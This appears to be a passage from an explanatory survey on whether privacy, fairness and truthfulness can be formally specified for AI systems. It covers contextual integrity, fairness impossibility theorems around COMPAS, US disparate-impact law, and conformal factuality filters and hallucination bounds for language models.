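This narrowness makes the definition easy to misuse. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2022), a report on a research project, finds that some organisations have used differential privacy, intentionally or not, to legitimise systems that are otherwise invasive. For example, a company that tracks its customers' every movement can truthfully advertise that its published statistics have a small ε, even though the customers may object to the tracking itself.

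### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum starts from that kind of objection in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and argues that privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gather and share it. A norm has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and a *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information may flow. When a hospital assistant sends a surgeon a diagnosis, for example, the condition is that the surgeon uses it for treatment.

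In this theory no type of information is private or public in itself. Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, points out that an interviewer for a bank job should not ask whether a candidate is married, although the question is proper on a date. Being in a public place does not determine whether information is private either. A toll collector who takes cash sees each car for a moment and forgets most of them. An electronic tag sends the car's identity to a central database, which links it to a credit card and keeps it permanently. The driver is on a public road both times, but the tag changes what information is collected, who receives it and under what conditions.

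Nissenbaum judges a norm by how well it serves the purpose of its setting. Medical confidentiality encourages people with stigmatised diseases to seek treatment, which also protects those they might infect. Citizens vote in secret so that nobody can pressure them, while their representatives vote openly so that citizens can hold them to account. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) describes norms as balancing the aims of parties such as doctors, patients and insurers in a way that serves their shared purpose.

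The two ideas are compatible. A norm could let a hospital release statistics to researchers if the release is differentially private with an ε of at most 1. Differential privacy would then be a transmission principle for one kind of flow, and other norms would cover emails to surgeons.

### Norms in temporal logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, turned parts of the theory into temporal logic. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, reproduces an example from a magazine report on this work. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American law on financial privacy, a bank that discloses a consumer's personal information must give the consumer a notice. As a condition on runs, this becomes:

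IF send(bank, third party, personal information)
THEN PREVIOUSLY send(bank, consumer, notice)
OR EVENTUALLY send(bank, consumer, notice)

If the bank sends the notice on Monday and the information on Friday, the run satisfies the norm. If the bank sends the information first, no finite log can establish a violation, because the notice may still come. The norm would need a deadline before a monitor could enforce it.

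Norms are either positive or negative, and a message is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies all the negative ones. The logic in the 2006 work could express norms about any person and any message, but according to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), only norms in a simpler logic without such general statements could be enforced.

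In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) went on to formalise every disclosure rule in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and in the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which covers American health records. The formalisation takes up about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. They estimated that 12 of the 15 financial clauses and 47 of the 84 health clauses would need little or no human checking for each message. They left out sections that contain only general requirements, such as that a company keep its customers' records secure.

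Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, work through a simplified hospital norm. Whenever p₁ sends p₂ a message m at time τ, and m carries information of type t about a person q, at least one of these must be true:

- t is not health information;
- p₂ is q's doctor at time τ, and the purpose of m is treatment;
- q consented to this disclosure at some time before τ.

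A program checks the norm against the hospital's logs and marks each basic statement true, false or unknown. If a diagnosis is sent to the patient's employer, the staff database shows that the employer is not her doctor, and the log contains no consent. All three conditions are false, so the program reports a violation. If the same diagnosis is sent to her surgeon, the database lists the surgeon's role, but no log records the purpose. The program therefore reduces the norm to whether the purpose was treatment and leaves that question to a human auditor. In tests on simulated logs, the program handled the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule.

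Privacy rules that depend on beliefs are also hard to enforce automatically. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, but no database shows what the hospital suspects. Datta and colleagues therefore treat human audit as an essential part of enforcement.

### Applying the norms to a language model

The hospital program also relies on the sender to label each message with the type of information it contains and the person it concerns. A record system can attach these labels automatically, but a chatbot has to deal with unlabelled free text. The sentence "she'll have to watch her sugar from now on" reveals a diagnosis without naming it, so a person or program has to infer the label.

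*GoldCoin* (2024) applies this approach to language models. In its example, a doctor sends another doctor a patient's blood-test results to plan treatment. *GoldCoin* translates this into statements about the sender's and recipient's roles, the subject, the type of information and the purpose, then matches them to the HIPAA rule that permits the message. If the translation is right, the legal conclusion follows mechanically. But if a language model does the translation, its labels are proxies, and a message with the wrong label can pass every check. Models often disagree about whether a reply complies with a written rule, so they could well disagree about labels such as "for treatment". Controls on an agent's tools avoid part of this problem because the software can often record where data came from.

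Some data have no obvious label. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, observes that GPS coordinates alone can escape privacy norms entirely because they appear to mean nothing. Combined with a map, they may show weekly visits to a cancer clinic. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) acknowledges that contextual integrity seems at first as vulnerable to such inferences as other theories, but argues that it helps in working out a response. One possible response is to treat the inferred diagnosis as new health information, subject to the norms for health. However, a company that draws the inference internally may never send a message that a monitor could check.

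The theory also requires established norms that can be written down. Critics call it conservative because it measures new practices against old ones. Nissenbaum partly accepts this and treats a departure from established norms as a reason to investigate a practice, which may turn out to be an improvement. In 2007 she thought web search was too new to have clear norms. The same is true of chatbots, which people use as a doctor, a friend and a search engine, sometimes in one conversation. A doctor may write down a patient's symptoms, but a friend who did so would seem sinister, and people have not yet agreed which of these a chatbot should resemble.

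## Can one formula stand for fairness?

Privacy has one dominant formula, which critics mostly fault for what it leaves out, while fairness has at least five in common use. Each fairness formula expresses a moral claim that many people accept, but some of them contradict one another whenever the groups being compared differ in the outcome being predicted.

This became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that both sides'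 figures were correct, and that the disparity ProPublica reported follows from the equal reliability Northpointe defended.

### Five definitions

*Demographic parity* requires a system to select the same share of each group. If COMPAS flags 40 per cent of white defendants as high-risk, it must also flag 40 per cent of black defendants. The criterion rests on the moral claim that benefits and burdens should fall evenly on groups, even if past treatment has left them different. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to hiring and university admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

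*Equal error rates*, ProPublica's standard, requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same for every group. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The rationale is that people who behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, note that when non-reoffenders in one group get higher scores than those in another, they have done nothing to deserve the higher scores.

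*Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. Among people with a score of 7, for example, the same share of each group must reoffend. Educational testers have long accepted this standard, and some of ProPublica's critics defended COMPAS by showing that its scores were calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues give a practical reason for it, because if a 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for one group and 40 per cent for another, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their race. Northpointe's own criterion, *predictive parity*, applies a similar idea to a single cutoff. It requires each group to have the same precision, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

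*Individual fairness* compares people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), as the condition that for any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system gives to each possible outcome for person x, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different two people are for the task. If a lender puts two applicants at a distance of 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues compare this to differential privacy, with similar people in place of similar databases. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the moral claim to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee this consistency, because a firm could interview equal shares of men and women while choosing the men on merit and the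 women at random.

Somebody has to supply d, which is difficult because people who are similar for one purpose may not be for another. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) makes this easier by requiring similar treatment only for similar subpopulations, not for every pair of similar people. An algorithm can then work from a small random sample of similarity judgements. Someone still has to make those judgements, and two loan officers might make them differently.

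*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. The idea is that race or gender should not cause the decision. Kusner and colleagues, who proposed the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), assume that a causal model is available for working out what would have been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) illustrates why one is needed with a 27-year-old man who has an income of 65,000 and a 60 per cent chance of getting a loan. Changing "man" to "woman" on his form is not enough, because gender influences other entries too. As a woman, he might have earned less in the same career. The checker has to work out the whole form he would have filled in as a woman, which cannot be determined from data without assumptions about causes.

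### Why equal precision produces unequal errors

Chouldechova's result needs only some counting. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the precision. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the system correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

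FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. Suppose the precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
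| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as an innocent member of group B, even though the rating is right 80% of the time in both groups.

Flagging more people in group B could equalise the false positive rates at 20 per cent, but then 160 of the flags there would be right and 160 wrong. A high-risk rating would mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending in group A and 50 per cent in group B. Alternatively, one could keep the precision at 0.8 and lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent. The identity implies that the system would then miss 80 per cent of the people in group A who reoffend, compared with 20 per cent in group B.

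In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the identity would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. The base rates are also open to dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such tools as predicting future arrest, which is a proxy for crime. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its measured base rate will be too high.

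Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem that applies to risk scores directly, without a cutoff. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who do not. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The core of the proof is short. Call the two average scores x, for people who reoffend, and y, for people who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

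p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

If x is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y must be 0, so the system gives everyone the right score with certainty.

The exceptions are of little practical use. Nobody can predict crime perfectly, and when base rates are equal, the easiest way to satisfy the three conditions is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The conflict shrinks as the groups' base rates get closer. In the worked example, base rates of 0.5 and 0.45 would give false positive rates of 20 and about 16 per cent.

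### Failure of formalisation, or a choice made visible

A sceptic can take these theorems to show that formalisation fails. Each formula captures part of what people mean by fairness, and a system that satisfies one will often violate another. Chouldechova says that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and that a tool can meet a chosen criterion and still do harm, depending on how people use it. The same error rates could be acceptable in one use and not in another. Some courts use risk scores to set bail or sentences, so a false positive means that someone wrongly rated high-risk loses money or freedom. American federal courts use a different score, the PCRA, to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false positive on the PCRA gives someone help they didn't need, and a false negative may be the more serious mistake.

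An advocate can reply that the formulas exposed a choice someone was already making. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it covers human decision-makers too. A judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict but leaves no record of which standard they gave up. Once a court knows the base rates, it can calculate the trade-offs of each definition and defend its choice in public.

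The mathematics supports the advocate here, since the conflict between fairness criteria comes from the base rates and would exist even if nobody had written a formula. But it doesn't help anyone choose between the criteria. An engineer can use a Seldonian algorithm to keep the gap in false positive rates below a limit, but must decide on other grounds whether that is the right gap to limit. The theorems rule out a single formula that satisfies everyone, though there may still be a good formula for a particular decision whose consequences people understand.

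### The four-fifths rule

Since 1978, American employment law has used a formula, the *four-fifths rule*, as a trigger for investigation rather than a definition of fairness. The rule appears in the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 60 per cent of male applicants and 42 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is low enough to make the hiring process suspect.

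The guidelines qualify the rule in both directions. If three of five men and two of five women get jobs, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would have removed the difference, so the numbers are too small to mean much. Agencies may also discount a low ratio if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of women or minority applicants. If an employer hires 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but chance would very rarely produce such a gap, and agencies may still object. The ratio is particularly uninformative when almost everyone succeeds. An employer who accepts 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another passes with a ratio of 0.92, yet rejects the second group five times as often.

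An employer may keep a selection procedure that fails the test after showing that it predicts or measures what the job requires, but should look for alternatives with less adverse impact. The statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, sets out similar steps. The plaintiff must identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. None of these steps reduces to a ratio. The rule itself is only guidance, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

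The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to let statistics alone decide such cases. In *Griggs*, in 1971, it ruled against a power company that required a school diploma or a test score for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. In 1989 it heard a case about a salmon cannery whose canning line workers were mostly non-white and whose other workers were mostly white. It held that the imbalance was not enough to establish a case of discrimination, because employers would otherwise resort to quotas to protect themselves. In 2009 it ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Court held that throwing out the results was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using them. Taking race into account to avoid unequal results can therefore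 violate the rule against unequal treatment, much as satisfying one fairness formula can violate another.

The American government now wants to resolve this conflict in favour of equal treatment. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), finds the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. It treats unequal results only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination, and counts tests and background checks as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not change the statute or end claims by private parties or under state law. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive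 parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring regular workforce reports from employers, which would remove a source of data by race and sex.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain, and that the legal test should remain whether a tool measures what the job requires. The two sides disagree about how strict that test should be, but neither defines fairness as equal selection rates.

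### Models with no fixed decision

COMPAS makes one kind of prediction about a known list of people, and someone can later check whether each of them reoffended. A general-purpose language model has no such list and no single outcome to check. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that the usual definitions of fairness either do not apply to these models or are impractical to meet.

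Error rates and calibration require a decision and a correct answer to compare it with. An email drafted by a model has no agreed correct answer, so it cannot be counted as a false positive. It may also be unclear whom the model affects. A search engine can divide users' attention fairly among San Francisco's coffee shops, but a model that explains how to roast coffee may use many websites without sending readers to any of them. The websites' owners have a stake in the answer even though it doesn't mention them.

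Even where a model does make predictions, the population it assesses varies from one use to the next. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20 per cent of people who would not reoffend and misses 20 per cent of those who would, wherever it is used. Its precision is 80 per cent in a town where half the people it assesses reoffend, but 50 per cent in a town where a fifth do, so an audit in one town does not carry over to the other. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no non-trivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on. Individual fairness would also need a measure of similarity for every task, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model for each.

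Developers cannot solve the problem by hiding sensitive attributes, either. This approach has limits even with tabular data. When married couples found that Apple's credit card gave wives much lower limits than their husbands, the bank that issued it said it did not use gender in its decisions. Text often contains sensitive attributes that are hard to remove without losing meaning. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a woman who finds a trip to South America easy because she was raised in Portugal. Without her origin, the text no longer explains why the trip was easy. Models can also guess people's age, location and gender from what they write online. And while gender should not affect a loan, it may be essential to a medical question, so a model with no information about it would be worse at medicine.

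Larger systems often combine several models, and the combination can be unfair even when each model is fair. Suppose a firm uses two screening tools, each of which passes half the men and half the women, and interviews only people who pass both. If the same men pass both tools, half the men get interviews. If the tools pick women independently, only a quarter of the women do. Each tool satisfies demographic parity, but the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.5, well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

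"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically, that new definitions designed for general-purpose models might avoid the problem, and that nobody has measured how far a model can partly satisfy the existing ones. Their argument does make it unlikely that a model could be certified as fair in all its uses. The older definitions apply again when the use is specific. An employer who ranks job applications with a language model has a specific decision to assess, a list of applicants and eventually some evidence of how well the people hired perform. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) could therefore discuss how existing law on adverse impact may apply to AI selection tools without a theory of fair language models.

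Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in particular contexts and ask developers to share data on real use. They also suggest that models could eventually help evaluate fairness in far more settings than people can study by hand, although the evaluating model may have the same blind spots. They are more skeptical of tests that change only a name or a dialect in a prompt, because a person from another group would differ in more ways than the text shows. The counterfactual-bias certificates described earlier make changes of this kind. They give a sound bound on how often a model reacts to a word, which is a narrower property than counterfactual fairness.

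### When identical treatment is the mistake

In 2024 Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see this as part of a wider problem with how researchers measure fairness. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. But some questions have different correct answers for different groups. A synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Jews. An American clothing shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

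Wang and colleagues built eight new benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 that call for treating them the same. Their first measure, DiffAware, is the share of the first thousand on which the model picks the correct group. Their second, CtxtAware, measures whether the model distinguishes only when it should. It is the number of correct picks divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second thousand on which the model wrongly distinguishes between the groups. A model that gets 600 of the first thousand right and wrongly distinguishes in 200 of the second has a DiffAware score of 0.6 and a CtxtAware score of 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treats groups identically has a DiffAware score of zero.

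The two models that did best on established fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case and sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Telling models to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

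The evidence is strongest for the four benchmarks about facts and law, where identical treatment produces a false answer. The other four depend on values. One asks whether more effort should go into recruiting black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts, and marks "black Americans" as correct. Many people would disagree, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion treats employment decisions made to change a workforce's racial balance as discrimination. Wang and colleagues recognise that users may hold other values, and advise choosing the benchmarks that suit a particular use rather than averaging across all eight.

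Models may be able to recognise relevant differences even when they score low on these value questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than deciding both whether a difference matters and what follows from it. In their method, the model first says whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, and then answers the question. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, and the four value-based benchmarks, this method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations. It usually beat even a method that showed the model a pair of worked examples from the same benchmark. Disabling the neurons most closely associated with recognising differences lowered DiffAware by 17 per cent on average, while disabling random neurons lowered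 it much less.

A high DiffAware score alone is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model can also raise its score by drawing distinctions everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also found that some models merely moved their tendency toward equal treatment into the first step. When the researchers corrected the first answer by hand, the final decision did not always improve and sometimes got worse.

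## Can truthfulness be specified without a source of truth?

The common formulas for fairness can contradict one another. Truthfulness is hard to specify for a different reason. The word covers four conditions that usually occur together, but each needs different evidence to check. Suppose a clinic's website lists its opening time as 8 a.m., but the clinic switched to 9 last week. A chatbot reads the page and tells a patient, "I'm 90 per cent sure it opens at 8." The time is wrong, but the website supports it. The answer is honest if the model represents 8 as the true time. The stated confidence may also be reasonable, because a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten when it claims 90 per cent will still be wrong one time in ten.

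| Meaning | Formal condition | What a checker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | states(S) ⇒ S is true | The facts |
| Honest | states(S) ⇒ believes(S) | A definition of belief and a way to detect it |
| Supported | documents D ⇒ S | The documents and a test of what follows from them |
| Calibrated | of statements made with confidence t, a share t is true | Many statements, each with a confidence and a verdict |

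In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) wrote the first two conditions in logic, as rules for every statement S. The authors call a system *undeluded* if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. A system that never makes a statement satisfies both rules, so a developer also has to require useful answers. The rules also permit misleading truths, such as "no customer has ever complained about this heater" when nobody has bought one. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid these too, but consider that requirement too vague for an enforceable standard.

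Nobody knows every truth, so Evans and colleagues propose a standard that a judge could apply with the evidence available. It forbids *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised as such. The chatbot's answer about the clinic would be negligent if a banner on the same page announced the new hours. This standard still needs an institution to decide what is likely to be false, and they warn that political interests could capture that institution and use it for censorship.

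Checking for honesty requires access to the model's beliefs, though it seems to avoid the need for outside facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answer is right. This is some help, but a signal that predicts accuracy is only a proxy for belief. Evans and colleagues argue that a developer could build a system too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs, and that training that rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood may produce a system that believes the falsehood. They therefore prefer to check statements against the world.

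Calibration applies to many statements together, so a single answer can violate it only if the stated confidence is 0 or 100 per cent. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace the idea to A. P. Dawid's 1982 example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

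### Deleting doubtful claims

A developer who cannot stop a model from making false claims may still be able to remove most of them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with *conformal prediction*, which calibrates a system on past cases. They count an answer as correct if it follows from a reference, which could be a Wikipedia page or everything a person can find through Google. Their method has four steps:

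1. A language model splits an answer into separate claims.
2. A program gives each claim a confidence score. One good method asks the model the same question five more times and counts how many of the new answers contain the claim.
3. People label the claims in n sample answers as true or false. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. The developer chooses an error rate α and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these cut-offs, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The program deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below it, and a model joins the remaining claims into a text.

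Suppose a chatbot writes short biographies, and one sample has four claims. Two are true, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two are false, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Removing both false claims requires a cut-off of 0.7, which also deletes the true claim at 0.6. Nine labelled biographies give these cut-offs, in order, with 0 for a biography that has no false claims:

0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9.

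For α = 0.2, the developer needs the eighth smallest (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.7. If a new biography has claims that score 0.95, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.4, the program keeps the first two.

The new biography also has a lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims, but nobody knows what it is. If the new biography comes from the same source as the other nine, its cut-off is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten. With probability 8/10 it is among the lowest eight, and then a cut-off of 0.7 removes every false claim. A developer who wants 95 per cent would need the tenth smallest cut-off, but there are only nine, so the program would have to delete everything. To avoid this, the developer needs at least 19 labelled answers.

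### What the 80 per cent means

The theorem states that

Pr(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is an average over the random draw of both the labelled sample and the new question. Its calculation assumes that all these questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The probability for a particular topic or sample of labelled answers may differ from 80 per cent. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time and found that the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits.

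The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, although the program would then have to delete far more true claims. It does depend on the labels, which are the method's source of truth. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each of three datasets by hand, checking facts with Google and accepting subjective statements as correct. Their theorem holds whether the labels come from experts, paid crowd workers or an automatic fact-checker, so a claim counts as true if the labeller accepts it.

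The main drawback is lost information. About 30 per cent of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims before filtering, and the filter raised this to 80 per cent by deleting about half of all the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the figure from 78 to 93 per cent by deleting about a quarter of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept his work at *The Globe and Mail*, which left the text vaguer but still useful.

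### Stronger guarantees and emptier answers

An average can hide poor results for some kinds of question. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that the original filter was less reliable on questions about people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. Their version lets the cut-off depend on the question and meets the guarantee separately for each group chosen in advance, such as medical topics. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a similar group-by-group theorem. No method can guarantee this for every individual question without making strong assumptions about the data or giving nearly empty answers.

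Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 per cent guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63 per cent guarantee allowed almost all of it to stay. In tests on medical questions, the probabilities they reported ranged from 50 to 85 per cent and matched the observed rates well. The fuller answer is more informative, but a patient may not want medical advice with a 37 per cent chance of containing an unsupported claim. A better confidence score can preserve more claims without lowering the guarantee. At the 90 per cent level, their score increased the average share of claims kept from 24 to 39 per cent.

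Other researchers have changed what the guarantee covers. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the expected share of false claims in image descriptions, rather than the chance that any claim is false. With a limit of 10 per cent, a system could put one false claim in every ten-claim answer and still comply. In a mathematical argument, deleting one step may leave a later step unsupported. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension called *coherent factuality*, which accounts for how claims depend on one another. It requires knowing those dependencies, which are often unknown. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling whole answers that already score well. This gave more useful answers at the same target, especially when claims depended heavily on one another.

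Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter on models given a reference text. They note that the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. If a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 40 contain a false claim, it scores 90 per cent, although only 75 per cent of the non-empty answers are correct. At high factuality targets, the filters they tested kept few of the true claims.

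The guarantee also failed when its assumption did not hold. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, with a large drop on mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. To do this, an operator would have to know in advance roughly how many such falsehoods to expect.

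### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala asked why a language model would produce the false claims these filters are meant to remove, even if its training text contained only truths. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. *Hallucination* here means a plausible but false claim about such a fact.

Their argument starts from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20 per cent of the facts in a sample appear in it only once, then about 20 per cent of further facts from the same source will be new. A model that imitates the source closely must therefore produce unfamiliar facts about 20 per cent of the time. It has no way to tell which unfamiliar facts are true, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the unfamiliar facts it produces will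 be false. With n training documents and probability at least 99 per cent, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

This bound is useless for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the right-hand side is negative. The 2025 analysis by Kalai and colleagues reduces that term to 2/364, and also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 per cent of them are about someone who appears only once. The newer bound implies that a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18 per cent of its answers wrong. Facts that appear only once are also the ones that differential privacy makes hardest to learn. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff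 in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that privately trained models hallucinate more.

Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Build a test from equal parts real statements and random errors, and use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

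rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the miscalibration, the difference between how often the model and real text produce statements above that threshold. The proof counts two kinds of mistake:

- If the judge accepts a share a of the possible errors, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|. Together they make up at least a share a of what it writes.
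- If the judge rejects a share b of real statements, then a share b of real text lies below the threshold. So does at least b − δ of the model's own text. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, and the rest consists of errors.

The rate of mistakes on the test is (a + b)/2, so adding the two amounts gives the result.

### What the theorems assume

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, emphasise that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, whether or not it is true in the ordinary sense. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia never makes counts as a hallucination. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. Das and Srivastava show that, under this assumption and if facts are rare, any model that makes statements outside its training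 data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger dataset does not prevent this as long as the model keeps making new statements.

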